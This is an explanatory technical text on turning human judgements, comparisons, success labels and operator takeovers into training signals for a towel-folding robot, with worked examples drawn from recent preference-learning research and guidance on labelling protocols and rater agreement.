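*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose pairs of stored attempts for people to compare. The method trains several reward models on the answers so far, with a value function for each, and looks for a pair on which the value functions disagree. Suppose one value function gives clip A 0.9 and clip B 0.4, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The first puts A ahead by 0.5 and the second puts B ahead by 0.2, so they disagree by 0.7, and a person's answer will contradict one of them. The method compares values rather than rewards because the models can also disagree about the rewards of behaviour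 that a good policy would never produce. Knowing which of two dropped towels landed better, for example, would do little to help a robot do laundry.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE reached an average score of 65 across ten simulated robot-arm tasks, against 57 for the next-best method. The advantage varied widely between tasks. In a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scored 79, compared with 14 when the pairs were chosen at random and 10 when they were chosen because reward models disagreed most about them. In a simple reaching task, the three scores were 88, 83 and 87. Ten answers would be too few for the laundry task, because a single careless click would make up a tenth of the data.

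Clips from different stages of a task also make poor pairs. If one clip shows a robot approaching a towel and the other shows the final fold, a preference for the fold doesn't help a robot decide how to approach the towel. In *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), people watched short clips of a simulated arm opening a window and tended to prefer those from later in the task, even though all the clips came from expert attempts. A reward model trained on such answers may learn mostly to give later stages higher scores.

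STAIR estimates the distance between two clips from how easily the current policy gets from the situations in one to those in the other. It then favours close pairs on which the reward models disagree. In a simulated door-opening task with 500 comparisons, the resulting policy succeeded 52% of the time, against 20% for an established method called PEBBLE. With 5,000 comparisons, the figures were 100% and 86%. A program answered every comparison using the true reward, so these tests measure the benefit of better pairs without human mistakes. The laundry could get much of this benefit by cutting its clips at the four stages of a fold and comparing only clips from the same stage, such as two first grasps.

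People may also need to be told what to look for. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The paper's method detects from the demonstrations that this distance was poorly taught, shows the person two movements that differ in it, and asks them to focus on it. In a user study, choosing pairs this way and explaining what to look at each helped the robot learn the person's preferences, and doing both helped more. The laundry could likewise ask employees to compare only how well the corners match. But pairs chosen for training can't be used to estimate the overall success rate, so the laundry still needs the random sample.

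### What labellers look at and where they struggle

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of clips in which a simulated arm moved a can between tables. Afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their screens and explained their choices. They considered safety (such as collisions and distances), efficiency (such as time and path length) and quality (such as smooth movement and a good grasp). Every participant gave safety or efficiency the highest priority.

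Many participants had trouble settling on a standard. One first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, but changed that priority after seeing it pick up a fallen can. When a person's standard changes like this, their early and late labels follow different rules. Participants also missed details, such as a light bump against the table, and struggled to concentrate on work that one of them called "incredibly tedious".

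Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling tool that marks key moments in the videos and points out unusual features. It starts with pairs of clearly different videos, so that people see the range of behaviour early. From time to time it repeats an earlier pair and suggests a break if the person's answer has changed. In a test with 42 people, half used this tool and half used a plain screen with two videos. Answers to repeated pairs matched 89% of the time with the tool and 79% without it. People took about 16 seconds per pair with the tool, compared with 12 without it.

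Of the 21 people with the plain screen, 18 overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force, neither of which is visible in a video. Eight overlooked the gripper's angle relative to the can, and none overlooked collisions. Yet this group was not significantly less confident in its labels than the other group, so asking employees how sure they feel is a poor check on their work. Checking whether their labels are consistent has limits too, because an employee can miss the same hidden rumples every time. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the labels, so it's unknown whether the extra four seconds per pair lead to a better robot.

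### A short labelling protocol

For the laundry, these findings suggest five rules:

1. **Write the criteria first.** One page should define a successful fold, with pictures of good, bad and borderline towels. New employees practise on about 20 varied clips before their labels count.
2. **Hide the policy version.** An employee who expects the new version to be better may judge it more kindly. The screen should also hide any score that the software has predicted.
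3. **Show the clips in random order.** Tiredness and changing standards then affect all robots and versions about equally. For comparisons, the left and right positions should be random as well.
4. **Offer a "cannot tell" button.** An employee who can't see the underside of a towel shouldn't have to guess. In comparisons, this button must be separate from "equally good", because two equal folds are a finding and a blocked camera is not.
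5. **Have people label some clips twice.** Repeating one clip in ten, unannounced, adds about 18 minutes to the mixed sample of 350. Half of the repeats go to the same employee and half to a colleague, and the log keeps both answers.

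## Turning judgements into a training signal

When an employee prefers one fold to another, that single judgement covers about 400 of the robot's decisions. Training requires numbers, either a reward for each decision or a direct change to the probability of each action. Converting judgements into numbers requires an assumption about how people judge, and if that assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the wrong thing even when people answer honestly.

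### From comparisons to rewards

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each fold has a positive strength *w*, and the chance that a person prefers fold A to fold B is A's share of their combined strength, *w*(A) / [*w*(A) + *w*(B)]. Writing each strength as *w* = exp(*R*) lets the score *R* be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*R*(A)) then gives:

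*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one attempt over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a reward model scores a neat towel fold 2 and a slightly crooked one 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the neat fold is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, while scores of 4 and 2 would give 0.88. The difference between scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose.

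The loss for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the employee prefers the neat fold and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the crooked one. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss, and each answer affects both scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option the employee didn't choose. That probability is 0.27 if the employee agrees with the model and 0.73 if not, so a misclick on an obvious pair has more effect than a correct click.

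To learn rewards for individual decisions from comparisons of whole folds, the model calculates a fold's score as the sum of the rewards for its 200 decisions. Each comparison raises all the rewards in the preferred fold and lowers all those in the other fold by the same amount. Over many comparisons, most of these changes cancel out because ordinary movements appear in good and bad folds alike. But a grasp four centimetres inside the corner appears mostly in rejected folds, so its reward keeps falling.

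Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this approach work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A policy acted in simulation while people compared clips of its recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A reward model learned from their answers, the policy learned from the reward model, and all three processes ran at once. After 700 human comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward, although each result from human comparisons came from a single training run. A one-legged robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

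Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can click on the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. If two scores differ by 10, a wrong click produces a loss of 10 under the plain formula. With the 10% allowance, the model gives each answer at least a 5% chance, so the loss cannot exceed 3.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same formula and loss. The rest of the training process has changed more. Researchers now often start from a policy that can already do the task, take some labels from machines, or train the policy without a reward model. Some also question whether people add up rewards when they judge behaviour.

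### Summed reward or regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses two clips of a car near a brick wall to show why people may not prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

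Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. When each action has a predictable result, the regret of a decision is:

regret = *V*(*oₜ*) − [*rₜ* + *V*(*oₜ₊₁*)]

Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, except that *V* now predicts the reward under the best possible policy instead of the mixture of policies in the log. The choice formula stays the same, with lower total regret in place of higher summed reward. When results depend partly on chance, the regret of a decision doesn't depend on how the chance turns out, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

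Suppose the laundry compares two five-second clips that start from the same bad grasp. In clip A the robot carries on, and in clip B it reopens the gripper and tries again. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful fold, both clips contain zero reward, and the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 split. But in the log, 80% of folds succeeded when the robot reopened the gripper, compared with 20% when it carried on. If reopening is the best move, clip B has a regret of 0 and clip A a regret of 0.6, which gives clip B a 65% chance of being preferred. That chance rises if people's answers are more consistent and training increases the reward scale to match.

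Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched a delivery van cross a grid. Predicting 50% every time would give an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean the models typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of about 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The instructions also gave participants an unusual advantage by telling them the dollar value of every event. With enough comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving, but regret did so more often when there were few.

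A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), explains why the summed-reward assumption often works even if it is wrong. If people judge by regret, the "reward" the network learns is the advantage under the best policy. The best action in every situation then scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy that maximises this score still chooses the best action.

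Small scoring errors can spoil this. If the network gives regripping +0.05 instead of 0, a robot trained to maximise the sum of its future scores could collect more by repeatedly opening and closing its gripper than by finishing the fold. Choosing the highest-scoring action at each moment, without adding up future scores, removes this reward for repetition.

Judging by regret is also hard for employees, who may not know the best way to rescue a towel. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people add the reward they see in a clip to their estimate of how the robot will do if it continues in the same way. An employee then only needs to judge how this robot's fold is likely to end. Clip length involves a trade-off, and in the paper's experiments both very short and very long clips gave worse results.

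Another option is to train people to answer the way the preference model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which groups of ten people learned to calculate either regret or summed reward in a similar delivery game. Each group's answers moved towards the model it had learned. Answers from the group trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than answers from untrained people, but answers from the group trained on summed reward did not. The regret training had no clear effect when people judged a different game, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

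The laundry can avoid much of the problem by comparing whole folds that start from similar towels. If chance plays no part and two attempts start in the same situation and run until the task ends, summed reward and regret predict the same preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole attempts for its simulated labels for a similar reason, although this makes it harder to tell which action mattered. For short clips, the laundry could ask which robot made better moves from where it started.

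### Spreading one verdict over an attempt

Most of the laundry's judgements are verdicts of success or failure. The scheme of Amin and colleagues, a small cost for every step and a large penalty for failure, turns them into rewards. The van in Knox and colleagues' grid likewise usually pays 1 or 2 per move and 50 for hitting a sheep. Suppose the laundry charges 1 per decision and 400 for a failed fold:

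| Attempt | Decisions | Failure penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 160 | 0 | −160 |
| Ordinary success | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Crooked fold | 200 | −400 | −600 |
| Towel dropped straight away | 5 | −400 | −405 |

The penalty for failure has to be larger than the time a quick failure saves. With a penalty of only 100, dropping the towel straight away would total −105 and score higher than an ordinary success.

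The value function then spreads the verdict over the attempt by predicting the remaining total at each point. Just before the first grasp of the crooked fold, the chance of success is 0.88 and about 190 decisions remain, so the prediction is −190 − 0.12 × 400 = −238. After the grasp, the chance is 0.45 and the prediction is −189 − 0.55 × 400 = −409. The grasp's advantage is −1 − 409 + 238 = −172. The −1 for the step cancels out because the grasp took no longer than expected, leaving only the 43-percentage-point drop in the chance of success multiplied by the penalty of 400.

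The size of the penalty also determines which corrections are worthwhile. With a penalty of 400, reopening the gripper gains 140 points by raising the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.80, and loses 10 for the ten extra decisions it takes, for a net gain of 130. With a penalty of 20, the same correction would gain 7 points and lose 10, so the robot would learn to carry on with the bad grasp. A penalty of 400 means the laundry would accept up to 200 extra seconds of robot time to turn an otherwise certain failure into a success.

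Comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine the penalty per step. Knox and colleagues (2022) point out that adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the model still predicts the same judgements. But the change can reverse which behaviour is best. For example, a robot will try to finish if it loses 1 point per step, but will try never to finish if it gains 1 point per step. A laundry that learns its rewards from clips therefore has to set the penalty per step separately or give every attempt the same length.

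### Interventions as negative labels

When an operator takes over, the log records a judgement without anyone filling in a form. RLIF, introduced by Luo, Dong and colleagues in 2023, turns these takeovers into rewards for reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the decision that prompts a takeover gets −1 and every other decision gets 0. If an operator takes over the crooked fold at second 12, decision 24 gets the −1. Training then carries the penalty back to earlier decisions, so a grasp at decision 20 also scores badly if takeovers usually follow such grasps.

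The robot learns to avoid takeovers and doesn't have to copy what the operator did next. This is useful when the operator can spot a mistake but corrects it clumsily. The weakness is that anything the operator doesn't interrupt counts as approved. A crooked fold can score 0, the same as a perfect one, so the laundry task would still need outcome labels.

RLIF also depends on a value function to carry the penalty back to earlier actions. According to *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning methods of this kind are unstable when they train large vision-language-action models. The paper's method instead uses human takeovers to adjust the policy directly.

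### Training the policy directly on preferences

Direct methods use a link between a policy's probabilities and regret. Suppose the best policy varies its behaviour somewhat and makes an action less likely the further it falls short of the best action. For a suitable definition of "best", an action's advantage then equals a constant, α, times the logarithm of its probability. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna and colleagues, 2023) replaces the advantage in the regret model with this expression. The policy then predicts which clip people will prefer, so supervised training on their answers improves it without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

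Versions for robots usually measure the change from an earlier policy. In the form used by Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, each clip's score is essentially:

score = α × the sum over the clip of log[π(*a*|*o*) / π_old(*a*|*o*)]

Luu and colleagues can also give later steps in a clip less weight. The two scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula.

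Suppose two clips differ in only one decision, whether to reopen the gripper or carry on. The old policy gives reopening a probability of 0.1 and carrying on 0.6. Before training, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, reopening becomes four times as likely and carrying on half as likely. With α = 1, the predicted preference for reopening rises to 8/9, or about 0.89, and the loss falls to 0.12.

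A worse policy can have the same loss. Suppose the probability of reopening, the preferred action, fell from 0.1 to 0.05, and the probability of carrying on fell from 0.6 to 0.0375. The ratio between the two changes would still be eight to one, but the total probability of actions that appear in neither clip would have risen from 30% to about 91%. Engineers should therefore check the probability of the preferred actions as well as the loss.

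After learning from 500 comparisons, a reward model can score all 1,000 of the laundry's daily folds, whereas a direct method learns only from the clips in the comparisons. But the direct method needs no second network, and the policy has no reward model to exploit.

A real robot can rarely try two actions in exactly the same situation, because nobody can return a towel to the shape it had before a bad grasp. Action Preference Optimization (Xia et al.) therefore labels each action separately. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The ten actions before a takeover are labelled undesirable, and all others, including the person's corrections, are labelled desirable. Training makes desirable actions more likely than they were at the start of the round and undesirable ones less likely, while limiting how much the policy as a whole can change.

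The policies in these experiments choose movements from a list of numbered codes, and the probability of a code doesn't show whether a wrong choice misses by a millimetre or by four centimetres. Xia and colleagues therefore also compare the policy's movement with the recorded one. Training gives more weight to corrections the policy is still far from matching, and to failed actions it is still close to repeating.

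In simulation, the team collected 50 attempts with human help for each of four tasks. Training on desirable and undesirable labels with extra weighting raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. The same kind of labels without the extra weighting gave 44.5%, and copying the corrected attempts gave 39%. Most of the difference between 44.5% and 48% came from one task, making coffee.

A real robot had to fit a square part onto a stick. Its starting policy had learned from 100 demonstrations, and the team added 20 attempts with human corrections. The method raised success from 65% to 85%, while copying the corrections left it at 65%. With the stick in new positions, the method raised success from 25% to 55%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gain from 65% to 85% is four more successes. But the method also did best with a different tablecloth and a differently coloured stick, which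 makes luck a less likely explanation.

The ten-action window is a crude way to assign blame. The real-robot demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, so ten actions last half a second. If an operator takes two seconds to notice a bad grasp, the grasp falls outside the window and the robot's later actions are blamed instead. In the laundry, each decision lasts half a second, so the same window would cover five seconds and probably include several harmless movements.

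When the robot can already do the task and people only want it done differently, direct training can work with little data. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had a robot arm place a cube on a plate 30 times in each of five rounds and selected the fastest 40% of attempts each time. The policy learned separately from these attempts and from all successful ones, then exaggerated the difference between the two when it chose its movements. After 150 attempts, the average time had fallen from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and success had stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, the success rate fell by 20% to 30% when the policy exaggerated this difference more. Speed is easy to measure, so the cube experiment doesn't show how well the method works when employees disagree about neatness.

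### Machine judges

All these methods can use labels from a machine. A success detector is a network that estimates, from images of an attempt, the probability that it succeeded. This estimate can replace the employee's verdict as the final reward. Vision-language models judged contact poorly in *FailBench*, but they may do better when they compare whole videos, where smoothness and progress also count.

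*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model described every video, covering how smooth the movement was, progress and visible contact, and then used the descriptions of two attempts to choose the better one. Three people judged 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the models agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 78% to 87%. In a simulator adjusted to match a real two-armed robot, average agreement was 90.9%. Agreement may have been higher there partly because the robot policies differed more, which made the choices easier. On the real robot, three of the six policies succeeded more than half the time and the other three less than 10%. Bigger models were not reliably better.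 In the adjusted simulator, one with 4 billion parameters matched the one with 32 billion.

When Wang, Ruan and colleagues swapped the order of the two videos, the models kept the same choice in 91.5% of cases. In close contests the models slightly favoured the video labelled A, so the team assigned the labels at random. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to score each policy instead of each fold. With at least 500 comparisons for each pair of policies, the ranking closely matched the ranking by real-world success.

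That is good evidence for using these judges to rank policies, where many small errors can average out, but weaker evidence for using them to train a policy. If all the disagreements on LIBERO were random, the judge would in effect be guessing on about 34% of pairs, compared with the 10% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for people. If the judge always makes the same mistake about the same kind of fold, a reward model will learn that mistake. The adjusted simulator also used rigid objects such as cups and blocks, which are easier to see properly than a folded towel.

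Newer reward models estimate progress throughout a video. Luu and colleagues give RoboReward, which has 8 billion parameters, as an example. They warn that such models need a lot of computing power, may show progress that didn't happen, and can do badly on tasks unlike their training data. They have an interest in stressing these problems because they propose an alternative, which measures progress by comparing camera images with a few demonstrations.

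Adding up progress scores over a clip can rank an idle robot above a working one. Suppose that in one of two ten-frame clips, a robot stands still with the towel 80% folded, and in the other, a robot takes a towel from 20% to 60% folded. The idle robot gets 8 points and the working robot about 4. Luu and colleagues instead use the change in progress during the clip, which gives 0 and 0.4. In simulated tasks, policies trained on the resulting labels, which required no human comparisons, did better than policies trained only to copy.

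*PrefO2O* trains a reward model on human comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapts it to a new task with labels that the software generates. On three sets of benchmark tasks, it matched or beat methods that learned from people's answers about the new task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also warn that labels from large general-purpose models can be inconsistent and differ from what people want.

Before relying on a machine judge, the laundry could repeat the *R2S-Eval* check on its own folds, with three employees and 200 pairs. In half the pairs, the two folds should differ only in small ways, such as a slightly crooked edge or a gripper that has caught two layers of cloth. A judge could agree with the employees on 80% of all pairs and still disagree with them on 40% of these difficult ones.

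## Errors, bias and disagreement in human judgements

Comparing a machine judge with three employees on 200 pairs can show that they disagree, but not who is right. Mixed labels can have different causes, and each needs different treatment. An employee may click the wrong button, a whole shift may favour fast folds because slow ones are dull to watch, or two customers may want different things, in which case neither answer is an error.

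### Random error, bias and disagreement

Suppose 80% of people truly prefer fold A to fold B, and one click in ten then lands on the wrong fold at random. A keeps 90% of its own votes and gains 10% of B's:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

A still scores higher, but the gap between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model understates the difference. Random flips reverse the order only if they affect more than half the labels, and the laundry can make up for the lost precision by collecting more labels.

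Now suppose 60% of attentive judges prefer a careful fold to a faster one, but 30% of all judges always pick the faster one. Only the remaining 70% judge quality, so the careful fold's share is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the faster fold wins. The same reversal happens whenever more than a sixth of the judges always pick the faster fold. Collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more certain. With 100 labels, the careful fold would still come out ahead by chance about one time in twenty, but with 10,000 the faster fold would win practically every time.

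In the third case, 60% of customers want careful folds, 40% want their towels sooner, and everybody answers accurately. A single employee who wavers between answers might produce the same split. Asking the same people again helps distinguish random error from disagreement, because someone who errs at random will often change their answer, while customers who disagree with each other will mostly repeat theirs. Biased judges also repeat their answers, so finding bias takes an outside check, such as turning the towel over.

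*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns language models, reviews evidence that neural networks tolerate much random label noise but learn errors that consistently lean one way. It also cites research in which larger datasets did not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias. The paper focuses on how raters' state affects their judgements, and raters working under the same conditions can share the resulting error.

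Some random errors are easy to recognise. *Residual Reward Models* contrasts two simulated judges, one who is inconsistent only on close calls and one who flips answers on easy and hard comparisons alike. The second judge produces labels that no reward function can explain, such as a preference for a towel on the floor, which software can look for. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a leading filter of this kind on errors that depended on features of the robot's behaviour, and found that they can be harder to detect than uniform flips. If labels repeatedly favour fast folds, for example, another label favouring a fast fold doesn't look like a mistake.

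### Measuring agreement

Suppose two employees label the same 100 attempts, agree on 90, and each call 85 successful. Ninety per cent sounds high, but two people who labelled 85% of clips "successful" without watching them would also agree often. By chance, both would say "successful" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and "failed" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, a total of 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the employees actually filled:

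κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same figures also imply that the employees agreed on 80 successes but only 10 failures, which is half of the 20 attempts that at least one of them called failures. For a laundry that wants to learn from its failures, this 50% agreement is more worrying than the 90% agreement overall.

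Kappa can fall as robots improve, even when raters agree more often. Suppose each employee later calls 98 of 100 attempts successful, and they agree on one failure. Their agreement has risen to 98%, but kappa has fallen to 0.49, because they would agree on 96% by chance alone. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether language models follow written rules, reports low kappas because most of the answers its raters checked complied with the rules. A laundry should therefore report kappa next to the raw counts, and probably calculate it on a set of clips with plenty of failures.

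Published agreement on labels for robot attempts is often high. Two experts who labelled 500 attempts for *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot data, agreed on the outcome 97% of the time and on the phase in which an attempt failed 91% of the time. This gap suggests that people find it easier to say whether a folding attempt failed than where it went wrong, and training needs both kinds of information. On a combined label that also covered whether to admit the attempt to the training data, kappa was 0.86.

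Averaging several people's scores reduces random error, and the first few people make the most difference. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot attempts from 1 to 10. A single expert's scores had a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the ten-person average had a reliability of 0.99. *BOT-Scale* (2026) had eight people rate 800 videos of simulated tasks and estimated that a ninth would raise reliability by only 0.003. The paper reports a reliability of 0.82 for one rater, and the formula behind its estimate gives 0.90 for two and 0.93 for three. Having two or three people score each laundry clip would therefore provide most of the benefit of averaging.

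None of these figures measures whether the raters are right. Eight people who watch the same overhead video can agree perfectly and all miss that a towel is rumpled underneath. Agreement can also make a machine judge look better than it is. *PROVE* (2026), an automatic evaluator for mobile robots, matched one person's reference labels on 96.8% of attempts, while a second person who relabelled 1,000 of those attempts matched them on 95.4%. This doesn't show that the evaluator is better than a person, because both were scored against the first person's labels.

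In a more informative check, the same project compared the evaluator's verdicts with those of the simulator's built-in success rules in tests of four policies. The two disagreed on 8,677 attempts. People reviewed all of these without seeing either verdict and agreed with the evaluator in 95.4% of cases. The laundry could similarly send a third employee only the clips on which two judges disagree. This focuses review where it is most likely to find mistakes, but it cannot find a mistake that both judges made.

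### Takeovers at inconsistent moments

An intervention records when the operator took over, as well as a judgement. Methods such as RLIF use that time to decide which action to penalise, so they depend on operators taking over at consistent moments. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency by collecting 100 videos of failed attempts across 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened.

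When the same person marked the same video more than once, over half the marks differed by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. In the laundry, a gap that long would spread the blame for one mistake over six or seven decisions.

The GAINS method predicts a range of outcomes for each action instead of trying to work out the correct moment for a takeover. An ordinary value function predicts only the average future reward, which blends attempts that an operator interrupted with attempts that the operator let run. GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before a takeover. The policy proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one whose poorer predicted outcomes are best.

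Suppose a quick grasp leads to a total of 9 in eight attempts out of ten and −1 in the other two, while a slow grasp always leads to 6.5. The quick grasp averages 7, so an ordinary value function rates it higher. If the robot averages only the lower 70% of outcomes, a cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used, the quick grasp drops to 6.1 and the slow one rates higher. GAINS also discards the highest predictions during training, because value functions tend to overestimate.

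In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, a reported 44% improvement over RLIF. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot committed an average of 28 more safety violations during training. In two simpler tasks, an older method that relies on copying good recorded actions did about as well as GAINS. On real robots picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB connector, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the connector, probably because operators couldn't see it well and took over late.

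In the simulated experiments, people chose only when to intervene and trained programs supplied the corrections, so the results isolate the problem of timing. Accounting better for inconsistent timing doesn't correct errors that operators make consistently. If operators habitually interrupt a safe movement because it looks odd, GAINS will probably learn to avoid that movement, and its caution gives the penalties from those interruptions extra weight. It also receives no penalty for faults that operators never notice.

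### Takeovers that come too late

Operators are also late more often than they are early. Some of the delay is reaction time, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The paper's learning method credits each piece of feedback to an action a fixed number of steps earlier, which in the laundry would be one or two decisions. A fixed shift can't correct for an operator who was looking at another robot, or who saw the mistake and waited to see whether the robot would recover.

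*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) explains why delay matters even if the correction itself is perfect. If a person grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the recording shows the learner how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the road.

The effect of delayed takeovers was tested on a simulated humanoid, with a program that took over after a small, medium or large build-up of error. HG-DAgger, a standard method, then learned to copy the corrections from datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 when the program took over after a small build-up, 3,714 after a medium one and 3,343 after a large one.

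To correct for late interventions, Zhu and colleagues ask people afterwards how late they were. A 1 means that the driver stepped in after a minor mistake, a 2 after a serious one, a 3 when a crash was imminent, and a 4 when it was too late to prevent one. These ratings help compare stretches of driving. A stretch where a distracted supervisor took over must have contained larger errors than one that a more attentive supervisor let pass, so the first was worse. From many such pairs, a network learns to estimate how bad each action is. The policy copies the corrections and also avoids actions estimated to be bad in situations where nobody intervened.

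People supervised simulated cars on three kinds of road. The table shows how often the trained policy ended a drive by crashing, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

| Road | Copying the corrections | Using the delay ratings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

On the highway, the cars also travelled almost twice as far, although slightly more slowly. This gain may be partly due to the amount of data, since people intervened more than 2,200 times there, more than on either of the other roads. At the intersection, the difference is about as large as the variation between results. With a method that treated the steps shortly before a takeover as bad and the rest as good, every highway drive ended early, which is strong evidence against treating a lack of intervention as approval.

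The method needs honest and reasonably accurate ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced people's ratings with the delay those people had been asked to aim for, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%. People also can't rate a mistake they never saw. The method looks back only over a fixed window, which is 30 steps in the paper's example. In the laundry task that is 15 seconds, so it would miss a bad first grasp whose effect appears only at the end of a 100-second fold. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

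### Standards that drift

Another problem is that people who score a robot continuously while it learns change their standards over time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores from 50 people who each watched software agents learn three computer games. Each person scored the agents on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen then looked for times when an agent repeated nearly the same behaviour.

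The scores for such moments often differed widely, particularly in the two longer games. Ji and Chen suggest that people at first reward an agent for exploring, then expect it to head for the goal. A network trained to predict the raw scores can't fit both a high score for a behaviour in minute two and a low score for the same behaviour in minute eight.

Their remedy assumes that a person's scoring standard stays the same for about five seconds. Each five-second window contains ten scores, which are compared in all 45 possible pairs. Two scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. When the feedback came from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, training on these comparisons worked better than training on the raw scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt.

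Ji and Chen therefore trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and had all the models vote on every pair of clips. The new label recorded how lopsided the vote was, so a split of 26 to 24 counted for much less than one of 50 to 0. With voting, results were about as good with all 50 people as with the best 15. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, the agents outperformed ones trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Training one model on everyone's comparisons worked well for bowling but less well than voting in the other two games.

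A laundry could apply the first idea to ratings by turning grades given within the same half-hour into comparisons. A stricter mood after lunch would then affect both grades in a pair. Ten grades make 45 pairs but are still only ten judgements. Comparing within a short window removes slow drift, but not a preference that a person holds all day. Voting dilutes one careless person's errors, but if most of the 50 people share an error, the result is a confident label that is wrong. The games had no physical robots, so the five-second window is a guess for slower tasks, such as handling cloth.

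### Leniency and rising expectations

People tend to judge learners leniently. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, and the imbalance grew as the learner improved. When people trained a program to play Tetris, 17% of them kept praising it even though it played terribly. The way people are asked for feedback can add to this bias, as the pop-up question in the experiment by Coroiu and colleagues may have done.

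Too much praise can inflate the scores and lead a robot that adds up its rewards to repeat an approved movement instead of finishing the task. Small scoring errors could similarly keep a gripper opening and closing.

*FailBench* examined the reasoning of vision-language models that judged robot attempts and found that they too leaned towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, so replacing human judges with these models would not remove the bias. Letting the models reason for longer did not help, and cropping the image to the area that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by only 2.4 percentage points.

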